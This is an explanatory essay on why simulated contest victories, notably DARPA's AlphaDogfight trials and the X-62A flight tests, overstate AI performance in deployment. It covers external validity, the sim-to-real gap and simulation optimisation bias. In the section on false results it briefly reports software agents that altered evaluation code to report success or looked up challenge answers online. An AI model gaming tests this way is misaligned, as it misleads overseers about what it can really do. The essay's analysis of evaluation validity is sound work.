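# When simulated contest victories overstate what an AI system can do when deployed

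## What a contest victory shows and what deployment requires

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long shown what their systems can do by entering them in contests with fixed rules and a score, such as chess matches, quizzes, races and simulated battles. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* recounts how Watson, the company's question-answering computer, beat the two foremost champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) by DARPA, the US military research agency that organised the event. Observers often conclude from such results that a system that beat experts can do the experts' job. Whether this follows depends on how closely the contest resembled the job, which the final score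 does not show.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people infer a system's wider competence from one ability because this works when they judge each other. A stranger who gives clear street directions can probably also explain how to pay for the bus, since such abilities tend to come together in people, but a program can have one without the other. Brooks's example was software that could label a photograph of people playing Frisbee but could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's general-purpose models answer that question easily, but the habit of inferring too much is as common as ever. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later went further, writing that observers' estimates of a system's wider competence are usually "wildly overinflated", though he supports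 this claim about frequency with examples rather than a count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the milder claim that general-purpose models' results on pre-release tests often seem to overstate their practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### Terms

A contest victory is a win over people or other systems in a simulator, a game or a controlled setting with fixed rules, such as a chess program's win over a grandmaster. Deployed performance is how well a system does the real task, with real equipment, people and consequences. For a delivery drone, it might be the share of parcels that reach the right door undamaged over a whole winter. Because a victory is a single event and deployed performance is a rate, comparing them requires a contest score, which is the system's success rate over many rounds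 under the contest's conditions.

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real world by computing what happens after each action. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone whose simulator uses lift, drag and torque to compute how the drone will move after a motor command. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. Swift's control policy is a small network that receives an estimate of the drone's position and motion and returns a total thrust and a set of turning rates. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find a policy that raises a numerical reward. The reward went up when the simulated drone made progress towards the next gate on the course and kept that gate in its camera's view.

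In games with an opponent, developers often add self-play, training the policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. A chess program can begin with random moves and play both sides of millions of games, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength.

External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) separate two forms of it in *External Validity*. Generalisability concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, as when a pollster questions a thousand voters to estimate the views of the electorate. Transportability concerns inference to a different population, as when a researcher applies a finding from Malawi to another country, and is generally harder to establish. Inferring performance in a job from a contest result nearly always requires transportability, because the contest's rounds are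 not a random sample of the situations the system will face in that job.

### Why contests take place in simulators

Despite that difficulty, there are practical reasons to hold contests in simulators. A simulated crash injures nobody and breaks nothing. Simulators can run faster than real time, with thousands of robots in parallel; Shi's lecture slides, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, show a policy that trained in 18 seconds on a 2020 laptop. Every contestant can also start from exactly the same position, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, consider impossible with physical robots.

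Simulation makes trials cheaper to run and easier to score. Studies on physical robots can typically afford tens of trials per condition, according to *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a simulated test for a cheap robot arm. The simulated version runs 916 trials and needs no referee, because the program already tracks every object's position. When the arm must place one object next to another, it succeeds if the two end up within two inches of each other and stay there for five seconds.

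Board games and video games are a special case because the game is its own simulator. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, this lets developers train a policy in an exact replica of the test conditions. A policy that wins such a contest has not yet had to handle conditions that differ from its training, as it would in whatever job an observer has in mind.

### Five conditions that can differ

A system may receive more accurate information in a simulated contest than in deployment. A simulator's designers can give the policy exact positions and speeds, whereas real sensors supply estimates. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the errors in these estimates depend on motion, temperature and lighting and persist from one moment to the next, while many simulators add only simple random noise of a fixed size.

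The real world may also respond to an action differently than the simulator does. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded force instantly, but real motors lag, and they produce less torque than the simulator computed when the battery's voltage drops under load.

A contest's rules fix which actions a player may take and which situations can arise. Brooks contrasts chess, where no unfamiliar piece ever appears on the board, with roads, where drivers meet blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. Each kind of event is rare, but there are a great many kinds.

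In a contest, an AI system often faces one player or a small group on a single day. A deployed system may face many opponents, some of whom have had months to study it. It also has to deal with people who are not adversaries but whose behaviour affects the outcome, such as customers, patients or pedestrians. Simulated people mostly follow predefined patterns with a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit errors in those patterns.

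The contest and the job may also define success differently. Hickok's two-inch rule is clear and quick to apply, but the owner of the arm may care more about whether the cup is chipped. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for cases where evaluators treat a convenient measure as if it were the thing people want, without evidence that the two correlate.

In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which includes the possible states *S*, the possible actions *A*, a transition rule *T* giving the next state after each action, an observation rule *O* giving what the sensors report in each state, and a reward *R*. Information corresponds to *O*, the world's response to *T*, the rules to *S* and *A*, and success to *R*. The opponent has no symbol of its own because, from one player's side, the other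 player's move is part of how the world responds. It still deserves separate treatment because an opponent, unlike friction, can find a weakness in a policy and target it repeatedly.

All five conditions also change after deployment. Users and environments keep changing, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) observes, so a contest that matches the job on the day of release may not match it later.

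### Splitting the gap

Take one policy and leave it unaltered. Its gap is

gap = contest score − deployed score,

where the deployed score is its rate of success under the conditions of the job. When the contest takes place in a simulator and the job is the same task on real equipment, this is the sim-to-real gap of robotics. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap, take its absolute value, and keep it apart from the reality gap, which measures how far the simulator itself departs from the real world. The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small, if the policy tolerates the differences. A critic who lists ten ways in which a simulator is unrealistic has therefore not yet shown that a victory in it will fail to carry over.

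Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if both use the same definition of success. If the definitions differ, evaluators can first regrade the contest by the job's standard, often without rerunning it. Whitfill and colleagues did something close to this for SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software and pass if their repairs satisfy automatic checks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitfill and colleagues found the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the passing repairs.

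Once evaluators have decided what counts as success, they can change the other conditions one at a time and retest the policy after each change. In a hypothetical example, a policy steers a drone that must intercept another drone within a minute, and it succeeds in 90% of simulated rounds.

| Conditions (invented example) | Success | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Contest as held | 90% | |
| Real sensors | 75% | 15 points |
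| Real sensors and dynamics | 65% | 10 points |
| Real sensors and dynamics, full rules | 55% | 10 points |
| Real sensors and dynamics, full rules, varied opponents | 45% | 10 points |

How much of the 45-point gap is due to sensors and how much to dynamics depends on which the engineers change first. When they started with the sensors, the sensors accounted for 15 points, a third of the gap, and the dynamics for 10. Suppose they had instead started with the dynamics and left the policy its exact knowledge of positions. The policy could then correct the drone's course as soon as it drifted, so success might fall only from 90% to 86%. Adding real sensors would then bring it to 65%, because the combination of real sensors and real dynamics is the same in either order. The dynamics would now account for 4 points and the sensors for 21, nearly half of the gap. The shares change because the two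 conditions interact, and bad information does more harm when the world behaves unexpectedly.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for models whose accuracy changes from one environment to another. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who contributed to it. The rule averages each condition's effect over every possible order of the conditions. Sensors and dynamics alone have two orders, so sensors account for (15 + 21) / 2 = 18 points and dynamics for (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, which still add up to 25. Four conditions have 24 orders and 16 combinations to measure, and each further condition doubles the number of combinations.

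Zhang and colleagues avoid many of those measurements by reweighting existing data to resemble data from the new environment. Their method assumes that anything that can occur in the new environment could also have occurred in the old one. A contest with restricted rules breaks that assumption by design, so reweighting rounds flown in still air cannot show how a policy performs in a storm. The missing combination of conditions has to be tested directly, which is harder to arrange for some combinations than for others. For example, while collecting data for Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues combined real dynamics with nearly perfect information by flying a real drone on position readings from an external motion-capture system.

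The gap can be zero or negative. It is close to zero for a chess program whose job is to play chess. It can also be zero by accident, when a harder condition in the field offsets an easier one. Deployment is sometimes easier than the contest because, as Brooks observes, most successful AI products have a person nearby who makes up for their mistakes. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks it up when it gets stuck.

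Simulators can overstate or understate a policy's success on a real robot. Hickok ran five policies in a simulator and on the physical arm, and the simulator overstated the success of every one, by 9 to 31 percentage points, although it ranked them correctly. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 41% and 43.5% in simulation but 50% and 55% on the real robot, so the simulator understated their success by 9 and 11.5 points. Training data likely explains the difference. Hickok's policies had no real data from the robot's own setup, whereas those in *GSWorld* learned only from real data, so the simulator was unfamiliar to them. If policies tend to do worse outside the conditions they trained in, simulated contests are more likely to overstate than understate their winners' real performance, because most winners trained in the simulator where they won.

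### False results and over-read results

A contest can produce a positive gap even if nothing was wrong with it. Kirgis and colleagues separate two steps that an observer takes from a score to a decision. The first, from the score to the system's capability, is a matter of internal validity. It fails when the score is an artefact, which makes the result false. For example, some software agents have altered the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they did, and others have found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. The second step, from capability to usefulness elsewhere, is a matter of external validity. It can fail even when the score is sound, if observers read too much into a true result.

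False results and over-read results need different remedies. Evaluators can expose a false result by reading the record of what the system did, or by closing the loophole and rerunning the contest. Rerunning the contest doesn't fix an over-read result, because even a thousand more wins in the same simulator would only make the contest score more precise, without revealing the deployed score. Artefacts can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one set of software tasks that led evaluators to underestimate the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

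Findley and colleagues add that validity is a property of an inference, never of a study as such. A contest can fully justify the claim that a program beats certain players under certain rules, while giving almost no support to the claim that it can replace them at work. Whether a problem counts as one fault or the other also depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator cuts an agent off after a fixed amount of computation. Kirgis and colleagues count the cut-off as a flaw in the measurement if the claim is about the agent's general skill at cyberattacks. If the claim is only about how the agent performs within that limit, the measurement is sound, and the open question is whether anyone would deploy the agent under the same limit.

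## Perfect information: the AlphaDogfight trials and the flight tests that followed

In September 2019 DARPA started the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest to find out whether an AI system could learn to win a dogfight, which is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The contest prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme to develop AI that fighter pilots would trust to fly alongside them. DARPA planned to test AI pilots in simulation, then on small drones, and finally on full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

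*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran it for DARPA. The agency wanted to know whether an AI could learn close-range combat at all, whether companies outside the traditional defence industry would contribute, and whether a competition would speed up development. It was not trying to find out whether an AI could replace a pilot in war, as DeMay and colleagues point out.

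### The contest

DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They all used a simulator that APL had built around JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. Each team supplied only an agent, the software that flew the simulated F-16.

APL also wrote opponents for the teams to practise against. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. A more advanced one, BUD FSM, identified the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. If an opponent closed in from behind, a scripted agent could slow down sharply so that the opponent flew past. The strongest, AlphaMav0, learned through self-play, in which an agent's newest version trained against a library of its earlier versions and met the more skilled ones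 more often. Once the newest version won often enough, APL added a copy of it to the library and continued the training.

The teams fought only APL's agents at the first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020, and first fought each other in May. The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020, with sports-style live commentary. On the last day the four leading teams played a knockout of 20-fight matches. Heron Systems beat Aurora 17–2, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron won the final against Lockheed 16–4.

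Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and, as C4ISRNET reported, flew with an imitation stick. Each of the five fights began with neither aircraft at an advantage, and Heron's agent won them all.

Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, according to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. It therefore had the same score against a person as the agent that beat it 16–4 in the final. Five fights are a small sample, and these scores could not distinguish a strong agent from a stronger one.

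### What an agent observed and how it scored

Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, report that the simulator sent each agent data on both aircraft fifty times per simulated second. Each agent received its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, orientation, fuel, thrust and remaining health. It also received the opponent's position, speed, orientation, rate of turn and health. None of these numbers contained sensor error, which is what engineers mean by perfect state information.

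The agent set the throttle and the three controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft, as a pilot would. The simulated F-16's flight control system then carried out these commands.

Tiny differences in these numbers decided some fights. Lockheed's engineers found that the same agent, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor. The differences were around one millionth, but they compounded 50 times a second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss or the reverse. The team fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Such errors need not lower an agent's overall win rate, since they can help as well as harm, but they show how much the course of a fight could depend on a precision that no aircraft's sensors offer.

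No agent ever fired a bullet. It did damage for as long as it kept the opponent inside a narrow cone extending from its aircraft's nose, two degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Within the cone, the rate of damage depended only on the distance *d* in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

An agent did 0.2 units of damage per second at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet. But the cone narrows closer to the aircraft, from about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet to 17 feet across at 500, so the most damaging shots needed the most accurate flying. The formula has no term for ammunition, bullet travel time or the spread of bullets around the aiming point.

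An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, which also happened if the opponent dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

### Gun attacks at the merge

Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without facing the opponent's gun. Lockheed's team trained one of its agent's policies to do this by rewarding it for pointing at the opponent from directly behind. The team rewarded two other policies for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and these learned to attack from every side, including head on. A fourth policy chose among the three ten times a second.

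A head-on attack gives neither aircraft an advantage of position, since each flies into the other's line of fire. The result depends on who aims sooner and more steadily before the merge, when the two aircraft pass each other. The simulated jets exceeded 500 miles per hour, according to Fortune (2020). At that speed, two aircraft approaching each other close from 3,000 feet to 500 in about 1.7 seconds. In that time an agent can adjust its controls 85 times, while a pilot who needed a quarter of a second for each correction could make about seven.

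Frequent corrections help only if the agent has accurate information about the opponent's position, and Heron's agent had no sensor error to correct for. At 2,000 feet the edge of the cone is 35 feet from its centre line, so a perfectly aimed shot misses if the opponent's estimated position is off to the side by more than that. An aircraft crossing at 500 miles per hour travels 73 feet in a tenth of a second, so a sensor delay of that length would cause a miss unless the software corrected for it.

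DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success in the knockout to aggressive, highly accurate forward gun attacks. They write that the same accuracy defeated Banger, mostly through quick kills at the merge. Aviation Week's *DARPA* links this accuracy to the agent's perfect state information, which allowed it to exploit its very precise control of the aircraft.

The organisers tried to give Banger equivalent information. The headset displayed the opponent's range, relative altitude and closing speed, and marked the opponent's position with an enlarged symbol. Banger still had to read these figures, judge what they meant and move a stick by hand, while the agent received them directly as numbers. The agent's advantage came from both exact information and fast, precise control. The 5–0 score doesn't show how much each contributed, or how much the agent's aim would have suffered with less accurate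 information. To find out, the organisers would have had to rerun the fights with simulated sensor errors.

Training rules also gave Banger habits that the agent did not share. In practice fights, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and the rules limit the angle from which they may fire the gun, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* explains. They also may not normally attack each other head on. The main purpose is to prevent collisions, but Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* adds a reason to keep a distance in war as well, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range is liable to fly into the debris and lose an engine.

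The contest's scoring took no account of either danger. An agent gained nothing from being closer than 500 feet, where the damage formula stopped, but the rules that Pope and colleagues describe contain no penalty for a near miss or a collision. An agent that learned from this score had no reason to break off a head-on attack early. The tactic may still be useful in a real war, particularly for an uncrewed aircraft that its owners are willing to lose, but a simulator that does not penalize collisions cannot show how useful.

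After four defeats, Banger changed tactics. "The kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said, according to Verdict. In the fifth fight, Banger manoeuvred hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, survived the early merges and lasted longer, but still lost. One fight is too little to show whether Banger had found a weakness, but it does suggest that part of the agent's earlier advantage came from surprise, which more practice against it might have reduced. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Bell, an engineer at Heron, acknowledged that the format had put the human at a disadvantage.

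DeMay and colleagues conclude that the top teams' agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". This qualification appears near the end of their article. The abstract omits it and claims more broadly that AI agents could surpass the performance of human experts.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had intended to move from simulation to small drones, but it went straight to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more. The jet was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, software from four developers flew it over Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The four were APL, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, which had by then bought Heron.

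The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

Those differences led to much more work. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Engineers also retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed flights overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024). Some of the retraining concerned safety. DARPA acknowledged in a video that the agent that beat Banger had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

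Hefron said that the simulations had also lacked rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, which the engineers added before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This seems to conflict with the same magazine's report on the trials, which described Heron's agent as staying within the forces a real F-16 can withstand. The two reports may refer to different limits or different simulations.

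In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against a human pilot in another F-16. These were the first dogfights in the air between an AI and a human pilot, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were aboard throughout and never had to switch the AI off.

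By the trials' damage formula, an agent that kept perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 500 in a head-on pass at constant speed would do 84% of its damage inside 2,000 feet. An aircraft that broke off at 2,000 feet would lose that share. If the AI stayed at least 2,000 feet away whenever it attacked in the flight tests, the tactic that defeated Banger would have been far less effective there.

The AI still did not have to find its opponent. At a press briefing that The War Zone covered, Hefron said both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements over a data link. He said these data were noisier than a simulator's. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, nonetheless described the aircraft as receiving perfect state data. Even with that help, he said, the team met many deviations from the simulations, which he called the sim-to-real gap.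 These must have come mainly from conditions other than sensing, such as how the aircraft responded to its controls.

Valpiani defended the data link as a way to isolate variables. The engineers wanted to see how the aircraft behaved with good information before adding the complications of sensors. The approach resembles the stepwise test in the invented drone example above, except that the engineers began with dynamics. The method is sound as long as nobody treats an intermediate result as the final one.

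### Two readings of the 5–0 score

Critics had objected to the trials soon after they ended. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. Cummings suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was exciting and relatively easy to program, and hoped for much harder tests to come. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, thought this was an oversimplification. McCulloh agreed that the result did not show algorithms could take over the cockpit, but expected it to stimulate useful research.

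DARPA's officials were fairly restrained. According to Breaking Defense (2020), they said during the final broadcast that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand it control in combat. Their claim was that AI could manoeuvre credibly in a simple one-on-one fight using forward guns. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then ran ACE, said the purpose was to build trust in AI whichever side won, and told C4ISRNET that the result came with many caveats.

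Later events support the view of the trials as a first step. AI software flew a real F-16 little more than two years after the final, and fought a crewed one nine months after that. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that the programme was about more than dogfighting. In his view, dogfighting let engineers start testing AI in the air, and the lessons apply to any task for an autonomous aircraft. A contest can be a good first step even if its score doesn't predict how a system will perform when deployed, because it brings in new developers and shows them what to fix.

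However, the flights do not show that the 5–0 score measured air combat ability. Engineers had repeatedly changed and retrained the software before the dogfights, so the policy that flew them was not the one that beat Banger. The live fights also had safety rules that the trials lacked. Most importantly, nobody outside the programme can compare the flight results with the 5–0 score, because officials withheld the outcomes. Valpiani cited national security, and Hefron cited classification. The public knows that an AI flew these fights without a safety pilot having to intervene, which is an important result about safe control, but does not know how often the AI won.

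One unnamed source close to the work drew a much wider conclusion, telling The War Zone, "If you can autonomously dogfight, then you can do pretty much anything else." Brooks warns against this sort of inference from one ability to many. A dogfight is hard to fly because the aircraft move fast and can easily collide. But flying is only part of most combat missions, and the data link handled finding and tracking the enemy. Hefron compared the problem to early self-driving cars, which could do well on a closed track and then fail in downtown San Francisco.

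### Replacing the data link

Sensors have difficulty tracking an opponent at close range, and human pilots still rely heavily on their eyes. A radar in an aircraft's nose covers only a cone ahead, and in a turning fight the opponent is often above, beside or behind. Cameras can cover every direction, but a flat image does not directly give distance or closing speed. Position reports from other aircraft can also fail when the fighters are very close together, because their tracks may merge. The X-62A had no onboard sensors that could track an opponent in every direction.

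In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), a military test pilot, estimates that the opponent's state on the X-62A might take up fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data per second. Some of those data would be wrong. Warning receivers report threats that do not exist, radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras can lose an aircraft that stands out too little from the sky. If an enemy jams an aircraft's satellite navigation, its estimated position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles per hour or more. Pope and colleagues had also listed imperfect and partial information among the additions their simulator needed, along with domain randomisation, which means training across many varied versions of the simulator.

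Tests with the data link continued into 2024. That May, an AI flew the X-62A with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard, pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

The Air Force tested an alternative to the link in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. An AI agent used the pod's data to steer the jet towards a T-38 (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the AI made 27 intercepts in eight flights.

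This removed the most artificial feature of the earlier fights, since the agent now acted on what the aircraft's own sensor detected. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, because the pilot or agent only has to reach a position from which to engage the target, which is roughly where a dogfight begins. The figure of 27 is a count, not a success rate. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the official account by Kohler, gives neither the number of attempts nor any sign that the target tried to escape. It lists planned additions, including a radar, which could supply the ranges that an infrared sensor measures poorly.

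The other advance of 2026 was the move to standard F-16s. The X-62A is one of a kind, and Search considers it too costly and slow a test aircraft for the Air Force's plan to acquire more than a thousand uncrewed fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch. The Air Force planned to convert six F-16s. According to Hefron, the converted jets can sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not at the time of its first dogfights.

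By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Each stage of testing since 2020 has removed some of the trials' conditions and kept others.

| Stage | Condition removed | Conditions that remained |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A flights, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated opponents and weapons |
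| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Simulated opponent, absence of safety rules | Opponent's position by data link, no live weapons |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Target's position by data link | Intercepts only, no dogfight |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Reliance on one research aircraft | Pilot aboard to monitor the AI |

A real enemy would test more than one of the remaining conditions at once. It would not broadcast its position, and it might jam radar, release decoys or hide against the ground. It also would not have to observe a 2,000-foot limit. None of the tests so far has made the AI rely only on sensors while fighting a hard-turning opponent. The two conditions can interact, so an AI that handles each separately may still fail when they are combined.

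The trials also simplified weapons by counting damage from the instant an opponent entered the cone. A real gun has limited ammunition, and its bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot must aim at where the target will be. With missiles, a pilot must also decide when to fire and judge whether the target can outrun or deceive them.

The largest difference is range. Verdict noted that the trials' format was closer to a Second World War dogfight than to modern air combat. Fighters today can fire missiles at targets far beyond the pilot's sight. Perfect state information would distort a long-range contest even more than it distorted AlphaDogfight. It makes aiming easier in a gun fight, but beyond visual range much of the work is finding aircraft, identifying them and guessing what they will do. A simulator that supplied every position would do a large part of that work for the contestants.

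DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA asked developers for AI that works with sensors, electronic warfare and weapons in realistic conditions, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). When DARPA announced the VENOM flights, Valpiani, who had moved to the agency to manage AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war. DARPA intends to test the systems on crewed F-16s before moving them to an uncrewed aircraft, according to its *AIR* page.

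## Errors in the simulator: why training exploits them and how racing drones were made to transfer

The AI that flew the X-62A had good information about its opponent, but the flights differed from the simulations in many ways. Every simulator contains errors because it computes motion from simplified equations and imperfect measurements. Tiny errors at each step can add up over a long task, and training tends to produce policies that score well because of the errors. Drone racing is an unusually clear test of ways to address this problem, since engineers have trained policies in simulators and then raced them against human champions on real tracks.

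### How small errors grow

A theorem called the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's score in a simulator and its score in the real world. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The lemma concerns a policy that acts in steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount *g*, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The policy's value is the sum of its discounted rewards. If *g* is 0.99, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so all values lie between 0 and 100 points.

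The simulator's error, *e*, measures how much its probabilities for the next step differ from the real ones. Suppose a simulated drone is certain to stay in the air for the next step, but the real one has a 0.5% chance of crashing. The simulator is off by 0.005 for staying up and by 0.005 for crashing, and the sum of these differences, the L1 distance, is 0.01. In the lemma, *e* is the largest such sum for any situation the policy could meet. The version of the lemma below assumes that the simulator gets the rewards right.

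*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the standard proof. The policy's real value in a state is its immediate reward plus *g* times the average value of the next state. Its value in the simulator follows the same formula, using the simulator's probabilities and values. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves *g* times the difference between the two averages.

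The averages differ partly because they use different probabilities. Using the real values in both averages isolates this effect. These values range from 0 to 1/(1 − *g*), so each is within 1/(2(1 − *g*)) of the midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint from every value shifts both averages equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Wrong probabilities can therefore change the average by at most *e*/(2(1 − *g*)).

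The averages also differ because the simulated values of the next states are themselves wrong. Call the largest such error in any state *D*. An average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so this effect adds at most *D*. Together, after multiplying by *g*:

*D* ≤ *g·e* / (2(1 − *g*)) + *g·D*

Subtracting *g·D* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *g* gives the lemma:

*D* ≤ *g·e* / (2(1 − *g*)²)

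With *g* at 0.99, an *e* of 0.001 allows a gap of about 5 points out of 100, and an *e* of 0.01 allows about 50. 1 − *g* is squared because a longer task gives errors more chances to occur and puts more future reward at stake each time one does.

These figures describe the worst case, and the second overstates even that. The standard proof allows the same probability to go astray repeatedly, as if a drone that had already crashed could crash again. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the simulator and the real world still agree, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − *e*/2 per step. This gives the exact worst case:

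*D* = 1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*/2))

| Error per step, *e* (with *g* = 0.99) | Ceiling from the simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.01 | 49.5 points | 33.1 points |
| 0.1 | 495 points | 83.2 points |

The last ceiling is meaningless, since no value can exceed 100.

The worst case occurs when a mistake is permanent. Lobel and Parr's example has two states, which could represent a drone that is flying and earns 1 point per step, and a drone that has crashed and earns nothing from then on. If the simulated drone never crashes and the real one has a 0.5% chance of crashing at each step, the real one has a 39% chance of crashing within 100 steps. Most errors do less harm, because a policy that keeps observing the drone's position can correct small deviations, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

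The lemma is also little help with simulators that predict a single next position. If the prediction is off by even a millimetre, the predicted and actual distributions do not overlap, so the L1 distance between them is 2, its maximum. Lobel and Parr cite related work that measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which suits smooth physical motion better. The lemma explains why small errors can matter, but engineers cannot use it to predict how a particular robot will perform.

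### Why the winning policy's score is too high

The lemma applies to a policy chosen without regard to the simulator's errors. Training selects policies that score well in the simulator, so it also favours those that benefit from its errors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate simulation optimisation bias.

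Suppose ten policies would each succeed in 60% of real attempts, and the simulator's errors in estimating their success rates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten simulated scores will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring policy will therefore average about 75% in simulation but still succeed in only 60% of real attempts. With a hundred policies, the top simulated score would average about 85%.

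In a second simulator with unrelated errors, the winner's average score would fall back to 60%.

Selection is still useful when some policies really are better than others. If the true success rates in the example also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 82% and succeed in about 71% of real attempts. It would be better than the average policy, but by only half as much as its score suggested.

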